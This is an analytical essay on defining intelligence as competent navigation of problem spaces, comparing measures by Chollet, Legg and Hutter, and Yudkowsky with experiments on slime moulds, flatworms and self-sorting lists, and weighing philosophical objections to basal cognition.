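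Judging by success alone rewards luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive. Levin's tests deal with luck by varying the starting point and the obstacles over many trials. Judging by effort also avoids the problem, but the observer then needs to know what the system knew, which is hard to find out for a cell.

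Chen cites a survey of experts in which 56% agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of nine definitions. Chen objects that adaptation is too broad, because tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can survive freezing, and some viruses can infect several species. The navigation definition handles this objection a little better, because surviving the cold counts as navigation only if the animal adjusts what it does according to where it is and what blocks it.

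### Having a skill or acquiring one

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far new situations differ from those it has prepared for. With unlimited priors or practice, a system could perform any number of tasks well and still fail at an unfamiliar one.

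On this view, the system that always steps to the right in the five-state row has a skill but no intelligence. The same is true of the navigator if its rule for looking two moves ahead is built in and never improves. An experimenter could compare two navigators with the same starting knowledge by putting both in an unfamiliar space and counting how many attempts each needed to become good at it. If one needed 3 attempts and the other needed 30, the first would be more intelligent.

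Search efficiency has a serious weakness, which is that it credits the gut bacterium with a search that natural selection did. Chollet's measure corrects this by treating the bacterium's response to milk sugar as a prior and giving no credit for it.

Some cells seem to pass Chollet's test, at least as groups. The immune system makes new antibodies by shuffling gene segments, multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit a germ, and responds faster if the germ returns. It can do this for germs that none of the animal's ancestors met. The yeast that had to make histidine while living on glucose is another good candidate, because the cells could not have inherited a solution. In both cases, though, the learner may be a population or a lineage, since the improvement takes many cell divisions.

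The flatworms are harder to judge. If they have an evolved response to depolarisation, most of their success comes from priors. They also lost their tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, so nobody has shown that they kept a skill. Some simulated gene networks change their responses after training, but it is unclear whether living cells do the same.

Chollet's definition is difficult to apply to cells because a biologist would have to measure how much information about a problem a genome already contains. Chollet also designed it for a different purpose. He ties intelligence to a scope of tasks and wants to compare general AI with humans, who start from similar knowledge.

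Chen objects that children learn faster than adults, so Chollet's definition implies that human intelligence declines with age. Chen also says the definition assumes unlimited data, but Chollet rates learners lower when they need more data. The objection about children doesn't depend on that error, but Chollet could accept the implication, since adults can do more than children partly because they have had decades of practice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes the sensible middle position that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but probably not all of it.

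### How small a target did the system hit?

The navigation definition may be closest to one by the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum. As *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes them, intelligence is the power to find an adequate solution rapidly in what appears to observers to be "an immense search space". Their definition already includes the time the search takes, the size of the space and the observer.

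Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, proposed a way to measure how small a target a system hits in such a space. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them. Then

optimization power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one reached)

The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means the target was half as large. In the five-state row, E is the best of five states, so reaching it gives log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The greedy climber stops at B, and three states (B, D and E) are at least as good as B, which gives log₂(5/3), or 0.7 bits.

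| System | Ends at | Optimization power | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | E | 2.3 bits | 0.6 |
| Blind walker | E | 2.3 bits | 0 |
| Greedy climber | B | 0.7 bits | Minus infinity |

Optimization power depends only on the outcome, so the blind walker scores as high as the navigator. K depends on the resources used to reach the outcome, so it distinguishes the two, but it doesn't count the climber's progress in reaching a fairly good state.

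There is a simple link between the measures when a blind search consists of random guesses that all cost the same. A target of *b* bits then takes 2^*b* guesses on average, so

K = 0.30 × optimization power − log₁₀(number of tries the system used)

If each dial on a bicycle lock clicks at the correct digit, a thief can open a ten-dial lock in at most 100 tries. This gives 33 bits of optimization power and a K of 8. A twenty-dial lock takes at most 200 tries, which gives 66 bits and a K of 17.7. K more than doubles, although the thief is no more intelligent.

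Yudkowsky thinks that to measure intelligence, we have to divide optimization power by the resources the system used, or by the amount of optimization that went into making the system, according to a summary of his next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. The thief gets 0.33 bits per try on each lock, so bits per try would be a better measure than K for comparing searches of different lengths, at least when each part of the problem gives its own feedback. Dividing by earlier optimization would also deal with the gut bacterium if we could add up the optimization done by natural selection, but no one knows how to do that.

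Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised objections that also apply to K. One commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account and can then achieve far more than Einstein without being more intelligent. Another raised the same difficulty as the sinking bead, asking whether the principle of least action would count as brilliant, since it always yields a better path for the planets than a person could pick.

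Yudkowsky's post contains a partial answer. Like Dennett with the lectern, he sees no point in talking about goals when a simpler description predicts just as much. Talking about goals becomes useful when we disturb a system and can no longer predict its steps in detail, but can still predict where it will end up. We can predict every step the bead takes, so we don't need to describe it as having a goal.

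### Why "arbitrary spaces" cannot mean all spaces

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that a search method that does better than others on one class of problems must do worse on another. This limits what Fields and Levin can mean by navigating "arbitrary spaces".

Suppose there are five closed boxes, A to E, and a prize is equally likely to be in each. Whatever order we open them in, we have a one in five chance of finding the prize on each of the five looks, so the average is

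(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3 looks

No strategy that avoids repeating a box can do better than this. Finding a box empty shows that the prize is elsewhere, but not which of the other boxes is more likely to have it.

Now suppose the prize is in E half the time and in each of the other boxes one time in eight. Someone who opens the boxes from E to A needs 2.25 looks on average, and someone who goes from A to E needs 3.75. If the prize is in A half the time instead, the averages swap. Neither person is the better searcher in general, because the faster order depends on where the prize is most likely to be.

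Memory gives a small advantage everywhere. A searcher who forgets which boxes are empty, and picks at random each time, needs 5 looks on average instead of 3. Compared with that searcher, anyone who avoids repeats has a K of 0.2. But avoiding repeats can at most halve the average number of looks, however many boxes there are, which limits K to 0.3. A searcher can only score higher in a problem like this by tending to look early in the places where prizes are likely to be.

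The same reasoning applies to the row of states. If all 120 arrangements of its five viabilities were equally likely, knowing the viability of one state would not help predict which of the others were more viable, and a rule such as "go uphill" would not help find the best state. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of problems, all methods do equally well on average if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and every reshuffling of its values is also in the set.

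Real problems rarely meet that condition, as Igel and Toussaint point out. A small change in a cell's gene activity usually has a small effect on its health, whereas in a shuffled space a tiny change would be as likely to kill the cell as a huge one. For quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem holds only in a few extreme cases. Cells can therefore search well despite the theorem, but only because their spaces have some structure that their methods exploit.

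"Arbitrary" can therefore mean that a space may consist of anything, such as voltages, genes or body shapes, but not that a competent navigator would succeed in every space. Fields and Levin propose that evolution reused the same strategies in one space after another. But a strategy for swimming towards sugar will work for gene expression only if the two spaces have similar structure, for example if good states lie near other good states in both. Biologists could test this in gene expression by making small random changes to a cell's gene activity and measuring how gradually its health declines.

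Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by giving simple environments more weight instead of counting all problems equally. Chollet avoids it by specifying the range of tasks. For organisms, specifying the range seems more informative, because it lets us ask which problem spaces a cell's methods suit and whether evolution or the cell's own experience produced that fit.

### Does the body count?

Chen compares six definitions of intelligence by how well they fit ordinary usage and how exact, simple and useful to science they are. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. Levin would agree that prediction matters, since a system needs it for most detours. But Chen's objection to defining intelligence as problem solving challenges the navigation definition.

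A person sitting inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision could solve more problems than they could without it, yet Chen thinks their intelligence would be the same. If so, intelligence can't be the ability to solve problems, because that ability depends partly on the body. For similar reasons, Chen wouldn't call a mouse or a slime mould more intelligent than a human just for getting through a maze faster.

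Search efficiency already addresses part of this objection, because the blind searcher uses the same robot. If the robot doubles the speed of every move, both searches take half as long and K stays the same. But a bigger change to the body can change the problem itself. A robot tall enough to step over the fence that blocks Levin's dog doesn't need to go around it, so its success isn't evidence that it can find a detour. Experimenters who compare animals with different bodies have to choose obstacles that block each of them.

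The thought experiment also depends on a driver who can climb out of the robot, and many simple organisms have nothing like a driver. The slime mould *Physarum* is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes, which widen or shrink as fluid flows through them. The network carries food, and its shape preserves a trace of where the flow has been. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes this as computation by the body itself. Taking away the slime mould's body would therefore leave nothing whose intelligence we could test.

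### A map in place of a definition

Solé and colleagues, who include Levin, draw three maps of cognition rather than trying to settle on one definition. One map is for living systems without neurons, one is for systems with neurons along with artificial agents, and one is for people working with AI. The first map has three axes, for the complexity of a system's spatial organisation, computation and development. It includes bacteria, slime moulds, xenobots and organoids, which are small organ-like structures grown from cells.

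Large regions of this map are empty. Solé and colleagues suggest that evolution has produced only a small part of what is possible, and that engineers could fill some of the gaps by combining living cells with artificial structures. That may well be true, but the map is weak evidence for it. Its positions are relative and its axes have no units, so we can't judge from the size of a gap how different the missing systems would be.

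Their treatment of mazes is more useful for the navigation definition. When researchers confine *Physarum* to a network of channels between food sources, it tends to settle on short, well-connected routes. In their model, the energy lost in a channel is proportional to

length × flow² / conductivity

so a channel twice as long wastes twice as much energy for the same flow. The model is equivalent to an electrical circuit in which the currents spread out so as to waste the least power. Solé and colleagues conclude that the slime mould does not work out the best route internally. The solution comes from the organism and the channels together, and they class the pair as a hybrid.

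A researcher who attributed the whole result to the slime mould would overestimate its competence. Comparing it with a blind searcher in the same channels helps correct for this, because the walls limit both searches equally. An electric circuit poses a harder problem, since current also flows mostly along the easy routes. To distinguish the mould from the circuit, an experimenter would have to look for something the circuit can't do, such as finding a new route faster after several earlier blockages.

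### Navigating language

Pezzulo and Levin place linguistic space at the latest stage of a sequence that began with metabolism. In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that AI language models also navigate linguistic space. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers that gives its position in an embedding space. Words with similar meanings lie close together in this space, and the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". As the model processes a sentence, each of its layers adjusts these positions to fit the context. If "it" refers to an animal, the position for "it" shifts to reflect that animal. Hartl and colleagues, who include Fields and Levin, call such changes remapping. They think cells and AI models both alternate between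 remapping a space and moving through it to reduce an error.

The comparison is loose for a single pass through a language model. The layers run in a fixed order, as Hartl and colleagues note, and the model doesn't go back if the result is poor. Its training reduces a measured error, but that is more like evolution than like a cell correcting its course. The comparison is closer for image generators that start from random noise and remove a little at each step, and for AI agents that take an action, compare the result with the task and try something else. An experimenter could test an agent much as Levin tests an embryo, by disabling one of the agent's tools and checking whether it completes the task by other means.

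Remapping would also bring the navigation definition closer to Chollet's, because a system with a fixed map and a fixed rule could navigate but not learn. But it makes search efficiency, K, harder to apply, because K requires the agent and the blind searcher to face the same space, and they no longer do once the agent redraws its map. Hartl and colleagues count the flatworms' response to barium as remapping, but the worms may only have moved to an attractor that their gene network already had. If the worms did change the map, a later exposure to barium should start them in a different place, even after their gene activity has returned to normal.

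## Which systems count as intelligent under this definition?

The definition permits two readings. On the gradual reading, any correction of error is enough, so almost everything counts as slightly intelligent. This reading follows Levin, who sees no sharp line between cognition and "just physics", and Fields and Levin, who put systems that only "roll down a hill" on the same spectrum as human minds. The strict reading counts far fewer systems, because it requires them to find new routes to the same goal in new circumstances. It follows James, who contrasted a frog that could get round an obstacle with iron filings that could not.

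The table applies both readings to ten systems. Some of the verdicts would change with a different choice of space or goal.

| System | Space | Goal | When the usual route is blocked | Strict reading | Gradual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron filings near a magnet | Positions around a card | The magnet | They press against the card | No | Almost none |
| Marble in a bowl | Positions in the bowl | The bottom | It rests against the barrier | No | Almost none |
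| Water running downhill | Positions on the slope | The lowest point | It forms a pool, which may overflow | No | Almost none |
| Thermostat | Room temperatures | The set temperature | The heater stays on, even if it is broken | No | A little |
| Self-sorting list | Orders of the numbers | Ascending order | Some rules get past a stuck number, others don't | No | A little |
| Slime mould in a maze | Positions and shapes of its body | Food | It leaves simple traps by avoiding its own trail | Yes, for simple obstacles | Some |
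| Plant | Arrangements of roots and shoots | Water and light | It grows around the obstacle | Unclear | Some |
| Liver | Levels of sugar in the blood | A normal level | It switches to another source of sugar | Unclear | Some |
| Evolving population | Possible genomes | Higher fitness | It gets stuck or finds another mutation | Unclear | Some |
| Person | Places, plans and sentences | Home, for example | They try another way or ask for help | Yes | A great deal |

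### Marbles, thermostats and streams

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to say what makes a system goal-directed. In the 1950s, Gerd Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite tried to answer this by looking at how systems behave, without assuming that those systems have minds. Ernest Nagel later developed this approach. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Nagel required plasticity and persistence, the same two properties that Levin looks for. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of its blood at about 90%.

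A marble in a bowl seems to have both properties, since it ends up at the bottom wherever we release it and comes back if we push it. Nagel didn't want to count the marble, so he borrowed a third condition from Sommerhoff, called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. The marble's position in the bowl determines the force on it by physical law, whereas an electrician could wire a thermostat so that a warm room switched the heater on. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because someone could also turn the bowl upside down, making the marble roll away from the centre.

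The strict reading excludes the marble for the simpler reason that it can't get around an obstacle. If a small ridge is glued to the side of the bowl, the marble stops behind it and stays there. A thermostat does slightly better, since it responds to an open window by running the heater for longer. But like the insulin pump, it can do very few things, and if the heater breaks it has no other way to warm the room.

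Water is harder to classify than iron filings because, unlike them, it can get past an obstacle. When a landslide dams a stream, the water rises until it spills over the lowest part of the rim, and it may then reach the valley by a new route. However, it gets over the dam only because more water keeps arriving from upstream. If the stream dries up, the pool stays where it is, even if a much lower valley lies a metre away on the other side. To exclude such cases, an experimenter should check whether a system that is stuck can free itself without a push from outside.

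The biologist Daniel McShea's account of goals covers even more systems and doesn't require intelligence. McShea (2012) argues in *Upper-directed systems* that food-seeking organisms, thermostats, torpedoes, embryos, people with goals and evolution are all organised in the same way, with something moving within a larger structure. For example, a sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched can use the Earth's magnetic field. If a current carries the turtle off course, the field can still direct it back. On this account, much of what keeps a system on course can lie outside it, so reliably reaching a goal isn't enough to show intelligence.

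### A slime mould in a maze

The best-known evidence for intelligence in an organism without a brain comes from the slime mould *Physarum*, a giant single cell that grows as a network of tubes. In *Intelligence* (2000), Nakagaki and colleagues reported an experiment in which they put food at two places in a maze filled with the mould. The mould withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a single tube connected the food by the shortest route. Nakagaki and colleagues called this a sign of "primitive intelligence".

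Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, explains how the mould can do this without comparing the routes. Each small part of its body expands and contracts rhythmically, and the rhythm speeds up near food, which draws fluid towards the food. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid thicken, and those that carry little decay. The shortest route carries the most fluid, so it grows at the expense of the others. Nakagaki's team gave a similar explanation in *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), suggesting that a simple mechanism of interacting rhythms may account for the result.

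This maze was not very demanding, because it had only four possible routes. A blind guesser would find the shortest in four tries on average, so even if the mould always succeeded at its first attempt, its search efficiency, K, would be only 0.6. The mould occupied all four routes from the start, so its achievement was more like walking every route and then keeping the best. The experimenters also didn't block the shortest route to see what would happen.

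*Thoughts from the forest floor* describes a harder test that Reid and a colleague ran later. Their maze had more than 32,000 possible routes, and the mould often settled on one that was longer than necessary. When the researchers changed the maze, the mould often withdrew completely and then flowed through it again. This time it always found a shortest route. The mould tends to avoid slime it has left behind, so the slime from its first attempt may have helped.

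*Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012) provides the strongest evidence that this slime helps the mould get round obstacles. The researchers put a U-shaped strip of plastic between a mould and a well of sugar solution. The sugar spread through the gel under the plastic, but the mould would not cross the plastic's dry surface. It moved towards the sugar, entered the U and could get out only by moving away from the strongest signal. The race in which cells followed a chemical through open channels had no barrier of this kind.

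Of 24 moulds, 23 reached the sugar within five days. The researchers then repeated the test on gel they had already coated with slime, so that a mould couldn't distinguish its own trail from the background. Only 8 of 24 reached the sugar, and the moulds spent almost ten times as long going over ground they had already covered. Without the trap, nearly all the moulds reached the sugar whether or not the gel was coated, so the coating didn't stop them from detecting or reaching sugar in general.

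The trap also helps distinguish goal-directedness in McShea's sense from intelligence under the strict reading. The sugar gradient gives the mould a direction, but following it leads into the U. To escape, the mould has to use a record of where it has been, though that record is on the gel rather than inside the cell.

*Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that, in later experiments, the slime trail helped moulds through open areas and simple mazes, but not through mazes with long dead ends. A mould that had entered a dead end was slow to go back over its own slime, which was the only way out. Under the strict reading, the mould is therefore competent only with simple obstacles. Even if avoiding old slime is an inherited rule, as a sceptic could point out, it produces new routes around a barrier whose shape the mould has never met.

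### A list of numbers that sorts itself

It is hard to be sure that an organism has no undiscovered mechanism that would explain its success. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, therefore looked for competence in a system whose rules are completely known. They used sorting algorithms, the short programs that students write to put a list of numbers in order. Normally one program moves all the numbers. In this study each number, which the researchers call a cell, moved itself according to one of three rules:

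- **Bubble:** swap with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
- **Insertion:** wait until everything to the left is in order, then keep swapping with the left neighbour while that neighbour is larger.
- **Selection:** start with the far left as a target, and swap with the number there if it is larger. If it is smaller, move the target one place to the right.

The team ran each rule 100 times on lists of 100 numbers, with up to three stuck cells. Some stuck cells couldn't start a swap but could be pushed by others, and some couldn't move at all. To follow a list's progress, the team measured its sortedness, the percentage of numbers that are larger than the number on their left. (The number at the far left always counts as being in order.)

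Sortedness sometimes fell before it rose. Zhang and colleagues call this delayed gratification and compare it to going around a barrier. They score it by subtracting the fall from the rise that follows, then dividing by the fall. With the bubble rule, the average score rose from 0.24 with no stuck cells to 0.37 with three. With the insertion rule, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and with the selection rule there was no clear trend. They conclude that lists using the bubble and insertion rules backtrack in response to obstacles, not merely at random.

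The trouble is that sortedness compares each number only with its neighbour. Here the bubble rule sorts four numbers, none of them stuck:

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order, including non-neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

In the first step, 4 and 1 correctly swap. Sortedness drops by 25 points because 1 is now next to 2, and 4 is next to 3. It then rises by 50 points, so this list gets a delayed gratification score of (50 − 25) / 25 = 1, although there was no obstacle.

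The last column counts the pairs that are in the wrong order, a measure the paper does not report. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order lowers this count by exactly one, because no other pair changes its order. The bubble and insertion rules allow only swaps of this kind, so by this count a list that follows either rule gets closer to its goal with every swap, whether or not some cells are stuck. The process is a greedy search, and the detour is an artefact of the sortedness measure. Stuck cells can change the size of the dips in sortedness by changing which swaps happen and when.

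Suppose a list is 3, 2, 1 and the 2 is an obstacle that can't move. Under the bubble rule, neither 3 nor 1 can get past it, so the list stays in reverse order, much as the filings stay pressed against the card. The selection rule lets 1 swap directly with 3, which sorts the list in one move.

The larger lists followed the same pattern. The next table gives the average number of neighbouring pairs still in the wrong order at the end of a run.

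| Immovable cells | Bubble rule | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The errors under the bubble rule are close to the largest possible, even though they look small. The rule can still sort the numbers on each side of a stuck cell, so only the two pairs that include the stuck cell can be wrong, making at most two errors per stuck cell. But if a cell is stuck near the middle of the list, about half of the other numbers will be on the wrong side of it. The selection rule performed best with immovable cells, although it was the only rule that showed no clear increase in delayed gratification. Delayed gratification measured this way is therefore a poor guide to whether a list can get past an obstacle.

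The study does show that lists of self-moving numbers are robust, since they ended with fewer errors than ordinary sorting programs when some numbers were stuck. With the bubble rule, a single stuck number that others could push caused no errors, presumably because its neighbours moved it. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as having no feedback, but each number compares itself with others before it moves and stops when the order is right. This is a local form of error correction, so the list has a small degree of intelligence under the gradual reading.

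The researchers also mixed numbers that followed different rules. The lists still sorted themselves, but during sorting, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster. When the team mixed the bubble and selection rules, the share of neighbours with matching rules rose from 50% to a peak of 72%, compared with 65% in a control where both groups followed the same rule. The team attributes this to numbers with a faster rule reaching their places first. The clustering was a surprise, but it is not evidence of a goal, since nobody broke up the clusters to see whether they would form again.

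Based on the model, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the proposed flatworm with stem cells from two species would become a patchwork, with each patch resembling one of the species, even if the two kinds of cell didn't differ in what they stick to. A biologist who found such patches would have to rule out differences in stickiness before counting them as evidence for the model.

### Plants, livers and populations

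Fields and Levin compare plants to slime moulds because both respond to their surroundings by changing shape. A root that meets a stone will often grow along it and turn downwards again at the edge. Roots have always grown among stones, so a simple inherited rule could produce the whole response: grow along whatever you touch, and otherwise grow down. To meet the strict reading, the plant would have to get round an obstacle where that rule didn't help.

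Between meals, the liver keeps blood sugar from falling by breaking down glycogen, a stored form of sugar. When glycogen runs low, it makes new sugar from other materials, such as amino acids. These are different means to the same end, but fasting is an ancient problem, and both evolved to deal with it. The liver's recovery from surgery is a better candidate for intelligence. If a surgeon removes some of its lobes, the remaining ones grow until the liver is close to its old mass, though its shape is different. But the cells may be using a response that evolved to deal with injury and poisoning.

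An evolving population often solves problems that are new to it. Bacteria can become resistant to an unfamiliar antibiotic by pumping it out, breaking it down or changing the molecule the drug attacks. It is less clear that a population has a fixed goal, because the fittest genomes change with the environment. Natural selection on its own also resembles the greedy climber, since it can't favour a harmful mutation for benefits it might bring later. A population can cross such a dip in fitness by chance, but that doesn't distinguish it from a blind walker.

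Fields and Levin suggest that biologists might model evolution as a very simple agent, which doesn't knowingly seek anything but may not be "completely blind" either. McShea's account seems sufficient for the bacteria. The antibiotic directs the population towards resistance, and there is no need to credit the population with intelligence as well.

### Does a definition that includes everything say anything?

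Levin's gradualism gives a reasonable answer to the objection that calling a cell intelligent is uninformative if even a marble is slightly intelligent. Differences in degree are still informative, just as it is useful to know that a kettle is hotter than a pond even though everything has a temperature. On Levin's scale of systems, a clock is at one end because we have to alter its parts to change what it does, and a person is at the other because a good argument may be enough. Levin also warns that attributing "hopes and dreams" to a thermostat won't help us predict or control it any better.

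This answer needs an equivalent of the thermometer. Search efficiency alone isn't enough, since it ranks a sinking bead above an amoeba. It is also hard to choose a measure by whether it ranks the obvious cases correctly, because people disagree about which cases are obvious. Okasha points out that Nagel and his opponents tested their definitions against examples they already felt sure of, such as the marble. They assumed that goal-directedness was an objective category in nature, but it might be something people project onto nature. Levin distrusts such intuitions, so he can't dismiss the marble just because it seems unintelligent, or treat the rat as a clear case of intelligence just because it seems clever.

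Fields and Levin separate living things from running water in a different way. Water on a hill is a "flat" system, which has only one level and simply loses energy. In an organism, organs reshape the options of their cells, and Fields and Levin think this arrangement makes the same physics look like cognition.

The difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A river also reshapes the options of its parts, because running water cuts a channel that guides later water. Fields and Levin can reply that an organ reshapes its cells' options towards a goal of its own, and a river has no such goal. But then we need another way to decide which systems have goals, which was the original difficulty. The reply also adds a condition to the definition, which refers only to competence at navigating a space, not to levels.

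It may be better to score several abilities separately than to give a single verdict. Lee and McShea argue in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components. We could similarly report how well a system copes with new starting points, disturbances and blocked routes. A marble in a deep bowl would do well on starting points and disturbances but fail completely on blocked routes. A slime mould would have some success on all three. The gradual reading would still be informative, because the marble's reliable return to the bottom wouldn't make up for its inability to get past a ridge.

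### Skilled in one space and helpless in another

A system's competence also depends on the space. A person who easily finds another way home can't raise the activity of a chosen gene just by deciding to. Sunbathing changes the activity of some genes, but the sunbather doesn't control those genes directly. Flatworms exposed to barium reached a workable pattern of gene activity that no human could have reached by choice. Under this definition, we can therefore say whether a person is more intelligent than a flatworm only if we specify the space.

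People can gain some control over spaces they normally can't navigate. Fields and Levin give yoga and biofeedback as examples. In biofeedback, a screen displays something a person can't usually sense precisely, such as their heart rate, and the person tries different ways of breathing or relaxing until the number changes. The screen acts as the missing sensor, which lets the person search this space much as they would any other.

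Humans can also navigate gene-expression space indirectly, which flatworms can't do. Someone who spent years studying the right gene might design a drug that raises its activity, using language, mathematics and laboratory tools that developed for other purposes. If we measure competence in one space at a time, we miss the ability to use methods from one space in another, which is a large part of what people usually mean by human intelligence.

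## Is this intelligence, or regulation under another name?

Whether cells are intelligent or merely well regulated depends partly on how the words are defined and partly on facts that biologists have not yet established. Critics of basal cognition accept most of the experiments on flatworms, slime moulds and embryos, but many of them reject describing the results with words such as "memory" and "decision", which psychologists developed for humans and other animals. Some also doubt the evidence that single cells can learn.

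### Does a flatworm represent its future body?

In *Cognition wars* (2018), the philosopher Fred Adams compares plants to a garage door with a sensor. The door stops when the sensor detects something in the way, and some plants fold their leaves when the temperature drops. In both cases information from the surroundings controls what happens next, but Adams holds that neither thinks. He objects to biologists describing plants and bacteria in mental terms only when they mean it literally. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, quote him as calling such descriptions "perfectly harmless" as a metaphor or an aid to research.

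As Chis-Ciure and Levin explain, Adams thinks cognition requires representations that are about something, present it under a particular aspect, and can be mistaken. Adams uses temperature to explain what an aspect is. The temperature of the air depends on how energetically its molecules move, so a person who feels a room getting warmer is also sensing a rise in that energy. But the person can think "it's getting warmer" without thinking about molecules.

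Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plants do more than garage doors. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for several days without sun. Adams agrees that anticipation would be a sign of cognition, but only if representations of the future produce it. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo think this assumes what is in dispute, because some theories of cognition do without representations. They are right, but the example is still weak because an internal daily clock could turn the leaves, just as a timer can switch on the heating before anyone wakes up.

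Chis-Ciure and Levin reply more boldly that flatworms meet Adams's conditions. They cite worms that looked normal but often grew two heads when cut, because an earlier treatment had altered the pattern of voltage across their bodies. In their view, this pattern represents a body the worm does not yet have.

This partly meets the first condition, since the pattern corresponds to a future body and changing it changes what the worm will build. But the setting of railway points also corresponds to a train's future route, and few people would say that it represents the route. It is also unclear what the pattern would represent. Only about a quarter of the pieces cut from these worms grew two heads, so if the pattern represented a two-headed worm, most pieces failed to build what it represented.

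Chis-Ciure and Levin add that the voltage works as a sign because its meaning is arbitrary. The voltage doesn't resemble a head, and cells build a head only because of how they respond to it. But the remote control for Adams's garage door also sends an arbitrary code, which opens the door only because an engineer built the receiver to respond to it.

Their case is weakest on the second condition. They argue that the pattern is counterfactual, meaning it concerns what the worm would build if injured. But a state can concern something absent without presenting it under an aspect. An alarm set for seven concerns a future moment, but it doesn't present that moment as breakfast time or as sunrise. People can think of one thing in two ways and be surprised to learn that it is the same thing. None of the flatworm experiments tests for anything comparable in cells.

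This condition may be too strict. A fielder can catch a ball by running so that it keeps a steady position in view, without needing a thought about the ball's path under any description. Cognitive scientists study how people do this, and if cognition always required such thoughts, much of what they study would not be cognition.

An example from the philosopher Fred Dretske shows why the third condition is difficult. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* describes marine bacteria that can survive only without oxygen and contain tiny magnets that guide them towards oxygen-free water. If someone moves a bacterium from the southern hemisphere to the northern one, its magnet leads it the wrong way and it dies. The magnet has made an error if its job is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if its job is to indicate the direction of the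 magnetic field.

The same choice arises for the flatworm, since a two-headed pattern is mistaken only if its job is to represent the body that natural selection favoured. The pattern also seems more like an instruction than a description. When a builder ignores an architect's drawing, we say the building is wrong, not that the drawing is false. The cells at a rear wound that grow a head in octanol may be a better example of error, because one could say they mistook the back of the worm for the front. But we would first need to show that their signals have the job of indicating which end is which.

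The flatworm therefore does not meet Adams's standard, mainly because of the second condition, but it does not have to meet that standard under the navigation definition. The slime mould that escaped from a U-shaped trap reached its goal by a new route, whether or not anything in it represented the trap. Chis-Ciure and Levin did not need to show that cells have representations to defend the claim that cells are intelligent in this sense.

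### Abilities that belong to lineages

Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, agrees with Levin that humans should not be the standard for cognition, but thinks the standard should be evolutionary history. Biologists distinguish a character, which is a trait defined across species, from a phenotype, which is the form that trait takes in one species. A narwhal's tusk and a human canine tooth look very different, but their position in the jaw and the way they develop make them the same character. Traits with similar functions can also have separate origins. Fly eyes and mammal eyes are not the same character, even though the same gene plays a key part in building both.

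Figdor thinks that researchers in basal cognition ascribe abilities too freely because they define each ability only by what it does. For example, they define decision-making as combining information from several sources and acting on it, usually in pursuit of a goal. Bacteria, plants and people can all satisfy this definition. But behaviour evolves along with the bodies that perform it. If plants and people share exactly the same basic abilities, then neither the change from simple to complex cells nor the change from single cells to many-celled bodies made any difference to those abilities. Figdor considers this highly implausible, though not impossible, and says the aim is not to argue against basal cognition as such.

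*Individuating Cognitive Characters* (Figdor, 2024) gives a good example of how to extend a concept to distant species. Stereopsis is the ability to see depth by comparing the images from two eyes. Scientists demonstrated it in humans in 1838, in macaques in 1970 and in praying mantises in 1983. Mantises do it differently. They judge the distance of moving prey by comparing changes in the two images, and this method fails if the prey is camouflaged and keeps still.

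In 2017 researchers proposed a broader definition: an animal has stereopsis if it gets information about the three-dimensional structure of a scene by comparing different lines of sight. This no longer requires two eyes, because some animals, such as mantis shrimps, have several lines of sight from a single eye. But the definition still includes a structural requirement, that the animal have more than one line of sight. Figdor argues that a purely functional definition of a cognitive ability is useless to experimenters until they add structural requirements.

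Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that their formal description of a problem space ties each claim about an organism to its physical make-up. The constraints on a flatworm, for example, include the surface tension of its tissue, which limits how sharply a bud of new tissue can curve. In principle, this answers the complaint that they ignore bodies, although their calculations of search efficiency make little use of these constraints. The complaint about ancestry remains, because biologists can measure surface tension without learning anything about a worm's ancestors, and two unrelated organisms could have the same constraints and the same score.

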